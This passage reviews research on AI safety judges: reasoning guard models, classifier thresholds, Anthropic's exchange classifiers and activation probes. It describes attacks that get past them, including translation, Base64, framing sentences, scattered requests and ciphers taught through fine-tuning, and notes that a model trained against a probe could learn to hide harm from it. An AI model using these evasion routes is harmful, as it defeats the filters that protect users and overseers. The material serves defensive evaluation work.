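On the new rules, reasoning raised the smaller model's detection from 32% to 86% with no loss of precision, so the model was not simply being stricter. On changed categories, the smaller model with reasoning caught nearly everything the changed policy forbade, but 44% of its flags were wrong.

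A line about framing moves the boundary of an existing category, which makes it more like the second test. It might make a judge flag too much fiction, which neither test measured.

Many guard models can't use such a line. WildGuard's prompt, for example, has no place for a policy. In a test of custom policies by Sreedhar and colleagues, WildGuard's F1 was 60, compared with 87 for a guard without reasoning that was trained on WildGuard's training data.

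### MrGuard in familiar and unfamiliar languages

MrGuard was trained on about 30,000 English examples and 6,000 in other languages. GPT-4o-mini translated requests into Arabic, Spanish, Chinese and Russian and wrote the analyses. For the reinforcement learning stage, GPT-4o-mini also produced versions with slang and references to local places and food.

Yang and colleagues introduced these versions in three stages. They translated each one back into English and measured how close it was to the original, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. Versions above 0.85 came first, those between 0.7 and 0.85 second, and the rest last. This ordering added 1 to 2 points of F1 over reinforcement learning without it.

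The table gives F1 scores on requests in MrGuard's five training languages and in three other languages per test:

| Guard | RTP-LX, training languages | RTP-LX, other languages | XSafety, training languages | XSafety, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 (no reasoning) | 53.5 | 37.2 | 40.9 | 26.1 |
| WildGuard (no reasoning) | 65.4 | 34.3 | 74.4 | 60.6 |
| GuardReasoner (reasoning) | 78.5 | 61.4 | 83.1 | 80.8 |
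| MrGuard (reasoning) | 91.0 | 86.9 | 94.6 | 92.1 |

MrGuard loses only 4 points on RTP-LX when tested on languages missing from its guard training (here French, Hindi and Swahili), while WildGuard loses 31.

Reasoning is only one possible cause of MrGuard's advantage. The closest comparison is Aegis 2.0, which has the same base model and was trained on the same English data. MrGuard differs from it in three ways: it reasons, its training data included other languages, and it went through reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues did not train a version of MrGuard with the same multilingual data and no reasoning, so it is unknown how much each difference contributes. GuardReasoner was trained only on English and still did much better than WildGuard in other languages, which suggests that reasoning has some effect, but the two models' training data also differ.

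Yang and colleagues measured consistency as the share of XSafety requests that get the same verdict in English and in translation. MrGuard was generally more consistent than the other guards, especially on unsafe requests, which could be partly because it is stricter.

Yang and colleagues placed harmful requests from MultiJail between harmless ones in less common languages, as in the Sandwich Attack. MrGuard's F1 fell from 96.5 to 92.4, while Llama Guard 3's fell from 77.1 to 8.7. Because MultiJail contains only harmful requests, these scores imply that MrGuard's detection rate fell from roughly 93% to 86%, and Llama Guard 3's from roughly 63% to 5%. The test included no harmless requests in the same layout, so here too, some of MrGuard's lead may come from a tendency to flag anything in that layout.

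When Yang and colleagues removed the language bonus, the guard wrote most of its analyses in English, and its F1 changed by less than half a point on each of three tests. Part of YuFeng-XGuard's training data has the model translate the text before analysing it. A reasoning guard can therefore work like translate-then-judge inside a single model, with the original text still available if the translation is wrong.

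### Verdict first or explanation first

YuFeng-XGuard, from Alibaba, gives its verdict before any explanation. Its first token indicates either a category of harm or "safe", and an operator can stop there or let the model write an explanation. The model generates text in order, so the explanation cannot influence the verdict.

The larger version of YuFeng-XGuard, with 8 billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 83.8 on multilingual responses across PolyGuardPrompts and RTP-LX. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard averaged 82.6 in loose mode, and NVIDIA's NemotronReasoning, a 4-billion-parameter guard that reasons before giving its verdict, averaged 77.6. These guards differ in size and training data. YuFeng-XGuard also flagged responses only at a confidence of 0.8, compared with 0.5 for requests. Its lead over Qwen3Guard is small enough that the choice of threshold could matter.

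*YuFeng-XGuard* also compares the two orders in the same model, which is better evidence about reasoning. Its developers trained a version on 2 million examples and had it give the verdict first in one run and the explanation first in another. They then repeated the comparison after reinforcement learning. The scores are F1:

| Text judged | Verdict first | Explanation first | Verdict first, after reinforcement learning | Explanation first, after reinforcement learning |
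|---|---|---|---|---|
| General responses | 80.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 | 80.9 |
| Multilingual responses | 78.5 | 76.4 | 78.2 | 78.6 |
| Responses to attacks | 83.8 | 82.1 | 83.9 | 83.6 |
| Multilingual requests | 76.3 | 74.2 | 76.5 | 79.3 |

Before reinforcement learning, explaining first lowered F1 by about 2 points in each row. The training examples had all put the verdict first, so the drop may reflect a lack of training on the other order. After reinforcement learning, the two orders were level on responses, and explaining first helped only on multilingual requests, where it gained 3 points.

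MrGuard's success with multilingual requests fits this pattern, but it may not carry over to responses. Users may hide their purpose in a request, while a response often shows its harm more openly, so analysis may have less to uncover. YuFeng-XGuard's developers decided that explaining first was not worth the delay, and released a model without the reinforcement learning stage.

### How much analysis is worth paying for

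Sreedhar and colleagues kept the base model and the training set the same and varied only the reasoning. Their guards learned from WildGuardMix, WildGuard's English training data, and the table gives average F1 scores:

| Version of the guard | Requests | Responses | Custom policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without reasoning | 83.4 | 83.1 | 84.5 |
| Full reasoning | 84.6 | 83.6 | 87.8 |
| Full reasoning, 5,000 training examples | 85.2 | 83.0 | 87.1 |
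| One sentence of reasoning | 84.2 | 83.9 | 85.4 |
| Trained in both modes, reasoning on | 84.8 | 84.2 | 86.8 |
| Trained in both modes, reasoning off | 84.9 | 84.4 | 85.5 |

On responses, full reasoning scored half a point higher than no reasoning, which is about as much as scores vary between repeated runs. A single sentence of reasoning did as well as the full analysis, with an average of 15 tokens instead of 300. The highest score on responses came from the guard trained both with and without reasoning, when it answered without reasoning. Training on analyses may therefore improve a guard even if it never writes them in use.

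The guard's overall score stopped improving after about 5,000 of the nearly 87,000 example analyses in its training set. Training on 500 examples, repeated 50 times, brought it within 3% of the full result. But the main comparison does not include a guard trained on 5,000 examples without reasoning, so the guard may have needed few examples partly because the dataset is repetitive.

Longer analysis helped more when the policy changed. One of the two custom tests, CoSApien, sets rules that depend on the situation, so graphic descriptions might be acceptable for a film but not elsewhere. On this test, F1 was 81.8 without reasoning, 83.7 with one sentence of reasoning and 88.2 with the full analysis. Deciding whether a fictional framing makes content acceptable is closer to this task than to applying a fixed list of harms, so if reasoning helps with fiction, one sentence may not be enough.

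A guard without reasoning took 0.019 seconds per item on eight A100 processors. Letting it reason freely added 170.7%, for a total of about 0.051 seconds, while limiting its reasoning to one sentence added 34.9%. These are averages for a system that processes many items at once. A user waiting for one verdict would notice a larger delay, because the guard writes its analysis one token at a time.

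### When a guard may flag only 1% of harmless text

F1 scores do not show how a guard performs at the low false positive rates that a live filter needs. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on GuardReasoner's data and tested it on four sets of requests and five sets of responses. With reasoning, the guard detected 76.9% of harmful items and wrongly flagged 15.3% of harmless ones at its normal threshold. When they raised the threshold until the guard flagged no more than 1% of harmless items, detection fell to 13.8%.

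Most of that fall comes from the stricter threshold, but reasoning also lowered detection. Without reasoning, the same model's detection rate at the same 1% limit was 40.0%, almost three times as high.

At these average rates, on a service where one response in a thousand is harmful, the guard would flag about 25 harmless responses for every harmful one it caught if it didn't reason first, and about 70 if it did.

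The averages probably flatter the guard on responses. At the 1% limit, the reasoning version detected 19% to 27% of harmful items in the four sets of requests but only 0% to 8% in the five sets of responses. Chegini and colleagues found the same disadvantage in QwQ-32B, a general-purpose reasoning model with no guard training. The table shows its detection of harmful responses at the 1% limit:

| Responses from | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
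|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 20.0% | 7.7% |
| HarmBench | 10.6% | 6.2% |
| SafeRLHF | 7.4% | 2.5% |
| WildGuardTest | 21.1% | 13.8% |
| XSTest | 94.9% | 73.1% |

To find the cause, Chegini and colleagues interrupted the analysis after each token and measured the probability that the model would answer "unsafe". In one example, the probability for a harmless request rose from 9% to 99% by the end of the analysis. The average over many false alarms rose similarly. Each sentence the model writes becomes part of the text it reads next, so an early suspicion can make the model more suspicious later.

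Raising the threshold removes false alarms without letting more real harm through only if the false alarms have lower scores. Suppose a guard reads 1,000 harmless responses and is allowed to flag at most 10. If it scores 100 of them at 0.99 after reasoning, the threshold has to go above 0.99, which also lets through every harmful response scored 0.99. Without reasoning, the model gave more scores in the middle of the range, including to many of its mistakes, so a threshold could still separate some of those mistakes from real harm.

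Chegini and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to tell the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain. This raised QwQ-32B's detection on one set of requests from 21.5% to 40.1%, but overall, reasoning still did worse than a direct verdict at the 1% limit. The second was to average the scores with and without reasoning, which requires running the model twice. Averaging worked well for detecting false statements in answers based on supplied documents, but they did not show results for harmful text.

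Prompting the model for a numerical confidence score is a poor substitute for reading its probabilities. When QwQ-32B reasoned before giving this score, it detected none of the harmful responses in three of the five sets with the false positive rate limited to 1%. Operators may therefore be unable to run a judge at a low false positive rate if they use it through a service that hides its probabilities.

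Reasoning is better suited to scoring a safety test after the fact, when the evaluator can accept more false alarms and correct the total for known error rates. Even then, how much it improves accuracy depends on the test.

### How current general-purpose models handle disguise and framing

The guards above are small, and larger models may handle framing better. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared five prompted judges with Jev, a commercial judge that returns probabilities for preset questions and writes no text. The prompted judges were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and three versions of the open-weight model GLM. The researchers list affiliations with Nankai University and Zhongguancun Laboratory, and none with TypeSafe AI, which makes Jev.

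The main test gave the judges 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench, without responses. When the requests were in plain English, the five prompted judges detected 79% to 89% of the harmful ones and flagged 9% to 17% of the harmless ones. Jev detected 79% of the harmful requests and flagged 27% of the harmless ones.

After translation into Chinese, each judge passed 8% to 14% of the requests it had previously flagged, with no clear difference between Jev and the others. Some of these misses may be chance, because the prompted judges changed 5% to 9% of their verdicts when Li and colleagues sent them the same plain requests again. Jev changed only 1%, so most of its misses on disguised requests are probably not chance. It passed 10% of its flagged requests after they were encoded in Base64 and none after they were written in look-alike letters. These figures cover only harmful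 requests, so they don't show whether the judges also flagged more harmless ones in Chinese or Base64.

An early version of the Chinese test was flawed because the translating model had silently refused to translate 43% of the requests. In that version, the prompted judges appeared to miss 23% to 38% of the harm, compared with 8% for Jev. The gap disappeared once every request had a real translation.

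Framing alone had little effect on the prompted judges. Calling a harmful request a thought experiment got at most 8% of the flagged requests past any judge, and claiming to be a researcher got at most 6%. A sentence asking only for a general explanation of why someone might do such a thing, for a slide about warning signs, got 56% past GPT-6 Astra and 54% past GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 9% past Jev.

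Li and colleagues then tested the two parts of that sentence separately. For the prompted judges, the teaching purpose had no effect by itself, while the request for a general explanation reproduced the whole effect. The judges responded to the change in what the user was asking for and seem to have ignored the excuse. That is close to the second step of a sound analysis, and Li and colleagues accept that passing these requests may be correct. The right verdict depends on whether the chatbot would explain only the motive or also the method, which a judge of responses could check by reading the response.

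Framing can mislead guard models much more easily than prompted judges. In a separate test on phishing emails, Li and colleagues added a sentence describing the email as a training example. Llama Guard 3 then missed 62% of the phishing emails it had caught before, while the prompted judges missed between 0% and 28% and Jev missed none. The study did not compare the prompted judges with and without reasoning, so their advantage may come from size or general training.

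### Reasoning without writing it out

Most of the delay in a reasoning guard comes from writing the analysis. Latent reasoning is much faster because it keeps the intermediate steps as lists of numbers inside the model instead of writing them out as text.

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) introduced LR-Guard, a guard of this kind for requests. Its teacher, ARBITER, makes the best case that a request is safe, then the best case that it is unsafe, and compares the two. This structure would suit fiction because the guard must consider both the innocent and the harmful reading of a story.

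LR-Guard replaces the three texts with 32 special tokens placed after the request: 8 for the safe case, 8 for the unsafe case and 16 for the comparison. The model processes all of them in one pass. In training, Islam and colleagues summarise the teacher's internal state for each stage as a list of numbers h and the guard's as z, and minimise

alignment loss = Σ [1 − cos(h, z)]

over the three stages. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so the loss is 0 when the guard matches its teacher. Other terms train it to predict the correct label and to reconstruct the teacher's written analysis.

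LR-Guard's F1 on WildGuardMix was 88.9, and its teacher's was 89.1. On one H100 processor, handling one request at a time, LR-Guard took 0.51 seconds per request, compared with 9.82 for the teacher, a 19.4-fold speedup. With 50 requests at once, the times per request were 0.06 and 0.66 seconds. Much of LR-Guard's time goes to writing the label and the phrases that made the request unsafe. Without these, it reached a verdict in 0.07 seconds.

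The comparison shows that a guard can keep its teacher's accuracy without writing an analysis. It is weaker evidence that the latent steps improve on a plain verdict, because the original WildGuard, which does not reason, also scored 88.9 on the same requests. F1 also doesn't show whether latent reasoning makes a guard as confident in its mistakes as written reasoning does.

Islam and colleagues found that the special tokens affect the verdict. When they replaced the tokens' internal values with those from a request with the opposite label, LR-Guard generally became less confident in the right answer. An operator can have LR-Guard reconstruct an explanation, which brings the total time to 2.8 seconds. But the guard writes the explanation after the verdict and learned to write explanations by imitating its teacher model, so the explanation may not describe how the guard reached its decision.

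## Does it help to show the judge more than the response?

A judge cannot reason its way to a meaning that depends on text it never receives. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a bread recipe and tells it to write "sand" for flour, "paint" for water and "garage" for oven. The chatbot answers, "Mix the sand with the paint, knead for ten minutes and leave it in the garage for half an hour." Without the request, this ordinary recipe looks like confused advice about home repairs. A decoding step would not help, because every word is already plain English and only the request contains the key.

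A developer can give the judge the request, or the whole conversation if the user set up the code in an earlier turn. Giving the judge the activations of the model that wrote the response may also help when the key to the code isn't in the conversation.

### One classifier for the whole exchange

Many guard models read the request as well as the response, but the output classifier in Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers read only the response. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, describes two kinds of attack on that system. One scatters pieces of a harmful request through a long harmless text, where the input classifier fails to detect them. The other gets the chatbot to disguise its answer, sometimes with a key that appears only in the request.

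Such disguises also make the chatbot's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 answered 74% of a set of difficult science questions correctly when asked normally, but 32% and 49% under two attacks that combined scattered requests with disguised answers. The difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which works as follows:

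1. It scores the request before the chatbot starts to answer.
2. As the chatbot writes, it reads each new batch of tokens together with everything that came before.
3. If the score crosses a threshold at any point, the system stops the response.

The system stores its computation on the request and reuses it for every batch. Cunningham and colleagues took a classifier they had trained to read requests and gave it the responses as well, without any special training.

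They then paid red-teamers to attack both systems. The attackers sought detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it met at least half as many marking criteria as an unprotected model's answer. An attack that worked on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

The attackers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against separate classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The rate fell by about half, but the numbers are small. If the two systems had been equally easy to break, there would still have been about a one-in-four chance of finding two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier. The times that attackers reported also suggest that the exchange classifier was harder to break. Four attacks on the separate classifiers worked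 on all eight questions, and they took an average of 27 hours each to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours.

Adding the request may not explain the whole improvement. The exchange classifier was a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5, a larger and more capable model than the old output classifier. The two systems also protected different chatbots, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt this mattered much.

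The exchange classifier may also detect that text is encoded without working out what it means. Cunningham and colleagues found that scattered requests often became detectable once the chatbot began to reassemble them, because the result looked like the ciphers that the classifier had learned to block. They don't report a false positive rate for harmless encoded exchanges, such as the bread recipe.

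### Screening in two stages

The exchange classifier took 50% more computation than the separate classifiers because a larger model now read the responses. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues put a model that needs about a third as much computation in front of a newer exchange classifier. The first model reads all traffic and passes about 10% of it to the second stage. It cannot refuse anything by itself, so its threshold can be low without annoying users.

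The second stage checks only the exchanges that the first stage passes on, so it can't catch harmful ones that the first stage misses. In a hypothetical case where the first stage passes on 95% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches about 90% (0.95 × 0.95).

The final version uses a linear probe as its first stage. Like the probes that Zhang and colleagues used on guards, it is a weighted sum of activations, but these activations come from the chatbot itself. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system then combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier. The table compares all four systems:

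| System | Computation (separate classifiers = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe first | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The two-stage system used 5.4 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. A newer, more efficient second-stage model accounts for a factor of 3, and the staging accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8. Replacing the first-stage model with a probe then cut computation by another factor of 8. The original system added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the chatbot. If the rebuilt version in the first row added about the same amount, the final system would add less than 1%.

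Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the original system. The rebuilt version is a closer comparison, and its refusal rate was 0.073%, so the final system's rate was about a third lower. Refusals were slightly more common with the probe than in the two-stage system without it.

The red-teaming results don't show that the probe made the system safer. Attackers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, and at the earlier two-stage system's rate they would have found between one and two. Experts outside the paid programme also broke the earlier system on all the questions, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

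### When the request misleads the judge

A judge that reads the request may judge it instead of the response. The first version of HaloGuard 2.0 did this, often giving the same verdict to a harmless and a harmful answer to the same request. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that guards react to keywords in requests according to the labels associated with those words in training. The attacker, who writes the request, can also fill it with text meant to sway the judge.

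This objection has partial answers. Lenin and colleagues corrected HaloGuard's tendency with paired training examples. In Cunningham and colleagues' live traffic, the exchange classifier refused about half as much as the separate classifiers, so access to the request did not increase refusals overall. Their red-teamers could write misleading requests and still found fewer vulnerabilities per attempt against the exchange classifier. An operator could also run a response-only judge alongside the exchange classifier, which Cunningham and colleagues suggest but did not test.

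Reading requests also gives the judge much more text to process. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues measured, it would process about 33 times as much text as if it read only responses. The added processing is much smaller for an operator who already screens requests, since the exchange classifier can both screen requests and judge responses. The added text hardly matters when scoring most safety tests, where a request may be a single sentence.

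### Reading the activations of the model that wrote the response

Some companies let customers fine-tune a chatbot on their own examples. A malicious customer can use this to teach the chatbot a cipher and then write in it without explaining the rule. The conversation contains no key, so an exchange classifier may do no better than a judge that reads only the response.

The chatbot has to recover the meaning of an encoded request to answer it. When it writes an encoded answer, it probably also represents what the answer means. A probe on its activations may be able to detect that meaning without decoding the response.

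Reading the chatbot's activations with a probe takes very little computation, because the chatbot produces them anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate judge with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

Training a probe for live use is harder than running it, because each label usually covers a whole exchange while the probe has to score every token. If an exchange starts innocently and turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe to flag the innocent part too. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time and weight the training error at each position t by

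wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) ÷ Σ exp(z̄)

where z̄ₜ is the average score at that position and the sum covers the whole exchange. An innocent opening with a score of −4 gets about a thousandth of the weight of a harmful passage with a score of 3, so training largely ignores the opening. In a harmless exchange, the same formula puts most of the weight on whichever passage looks most suspicious, and so penalises false alarms heavily.

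Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 harmful exchanges from red-teaming, with the threshold set to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The probe missed about 1.4% of the harmful exchanges, slightly more than the fine-tuned Haiku 4.5 did, but it also flagged more harmless scientific requests than Haiku. The two judges made different mistakes, and averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. The paper gives no separate results for encoded responses.

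### Ciphers learned through fine-tuning

In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues (2025) tested probes on this kind of attack. They fine-tuned some copies of Llama 3.1 70B on seven ciphers, including letter substitutions and verses that hide one word in each line, and other copies on ordinary tasks. The probes monitored the fine-tuned models while they were in use, not the customer's training data.

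The probe learned from four of the ciphers. Youstra and colleagues then tested it on all seven, alongside three other monitors:

| Monitor | Harm detected, four ciphers from the probe's training | Harm detected, three other ciphers |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 100% | 97% to 99.5% |
| The fine-tuned model, asked to judge | 87% to 99.9% | 88.5% to 99.7% |
| A prompted Claude model | 46% to 100% | 81% to 100% |
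| OpenAI's moderation model | 0% | 0% to 0.2% |

The prompted monitors, which had instructions to look for encoded messages, did worst on the two ciphers that look like ordinary verse. This suggests that their success on the other ciphers came largely from spotting strange text. The probe detected at least 99% of the harm hidden in verse.

But the only enciphered text Youstra and colleagues tested was harmful, so a probe that flagged all enciphered text would have scored 100%. By their description, the harmful training examples came from models that had learned ciphers and the harmless ones from models that had learned ordinary tasks, so the probe may have learned to flag the encoding itself. They kept the training and test prompts separate, so the probe could not succeed by recognising repeated prompts, but it could still have relied on the format.

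A probe trained only on plain text did poorly on unfamiliar ciphers, and adding one family of ciphers to its training improved it sharply. Youstra and colleagues take this as a sign that the probe learned to recognise harm regardless of the cipher, but it could equally have learned to treat ciphers themselves as harmful.

### The same probe before and after the model learns a cipher

A later experiment better answers the question about format. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to detect help with biological weapons. They encoded the user's side of test conversations in five ciphers and measured how well the probe separated harmful conversations from harmless ones. They then fine-tuned the model on each cipher, using ordinary conversations and explanations of the cipher's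 rule, and attached the same probe without retraining it.

The table gives the AUROC as a percentage, so guessing would score 50% and perfect separation 100%.

| Cipher | "hello" in the cipher | AUROC before fine-tuning | AUROC after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number code for each character | 104_101_108_108_111 | 61.3% | 98.0% |
| Letters reordered by Fibonacci numbers | lleho | 62.0% | 98.8% |
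| Grid coordinates for each letter | 3214313134 | 61.5% | 97.1% |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | ehllo | 64.2% | 98.9% |
| Random but fixed letter substitution | (depends on the random key) | 61.5% | 98.7% |

On plain text, the AUROC was 99.9%. (The paper's abstract claims over 98.85% on the ciphers, which this probe reached on only one of the five.)

Before fine-tuning, the model could not read the ciphers and the probe did little better than chance. Even that small advantage may not reflect meaning, since Zhang and colleagues found that a probe can reach a substantial AUROC from length alone. After fine-tuning, the probe worked almost as well as on plain text. Length and format are unlikely to explain the rise, because the probe and the ciphers stayed the same and only the model's ability to read the ciphers changed.

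The attacker needs a cipher that the model can read, but teaching the model to read it also makes the content visible to the probe. An outsider who has only the text could run it through another open model and probe that one, but the low scores before fine-tuning suggest that the probe would do poorly if that model did not know the cipher.

The test encoded users' messages, not the model's responses. A model writing in a cipher must represent something about the content, but it has not been tested whether a probe would work as well on those responses as on users' encoded messages.

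He and colleagues also tested transfer between languages. A probe trained only on English conversations reached an AUROC of 99.7% on conversations in other languages, compared with 99.9% on English ones. Training on all the languages raised the 99.7% figure by less than a tenth of a point. The result groups the other languages together, so it could hide a weakness in one of them.

### False alarms and attackers who know about the probe

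AUROC covers every possible threshold, including many that no live filter could use. He and colleagues' probe averaged 98.2% on two sets of plain conversations about biology. The average was 82.2% on a version of AUROC that counts only false positive rates between 0.1% and 10% and gives more weight to the lowest. They report only ordinary AUROC for the ciphers, so it's unclear how much encoded harm the probe would catch at a false positive rate low enough for live use.

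Many false alarms come from single words. A probe may react to "Ebola" when a novelist is asking for help naming an invented disease. To prevent this, He and colleagues score an exchange by averaging its eight highest-scoring windows of 16 tokens, so that one extreme score counts for less. They also penalize the probe in training when its scores within a harmless exchange vary too much. Together, these changes raised the score on the stricter measure to 82.2%, from 65.4% for a probe trained with Cunningham and colleagues' method.

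The new probe did not flag the novelist's question, but most of the probes that He and colleagues compared flagged players' requests for tips on a video game about spreading a virus. So access to the model's activations is not enough to determine whether a fictional frame makes a text harmless.

An attacker might also adapt to the probe. Neither Youstra and colleagues nor He and colleagues tested attackers who knew how the probe worked and tried to defeat it. He and colleagues suggest that such an attacker could surround harmful content with harmless text to dilute the evidence. Cunningham and colleagues' red-teamers attacked a system that had a probe, but it also had a separate classifier.

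### Where each addition is possible

A judge can read the request in almost any setting, but using a probe requires running the model and reading its activations.

| Use of the judge | The request | The model's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a safety test | Available, often with the original undisguised version | Available for open models, or to the developer |
| Filtering a live system | Available, but only in the form the user typed | Available to whoever runs the model |
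| Supplying the reward in training | Available | Available, but training changes them |

An evaluator who disguised the request can show the judge the original and the key to any code used, but a live filter has only the disguised version. Outside evaluators who access a model through a paid service usually cannot read its activations, so they would need the developer's help to use a probe.

Operators also need a new probe for each new model, although training one takes little compute. The probe from He and colleagues has 262,000 parameters, compared with about 90 million for the classifier they fine-tuned from the same model. Their results on ciphers suggest that a probe can still work without retraining after a customer fine-tunes the model, which matters when the operator may not keep the customer's data.

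Using a probe as a reward is riskier than using it as a filter. A model in training can earn a better score by becoming less harmful, by changing its wording, or by representing the same harm in a way that the probe no longer detects. The last of these doesn't work against a judge that reads only text. The studies by Youstra, He and Cunningham all used probes to monitor a model, and none trained a model against its own probe.
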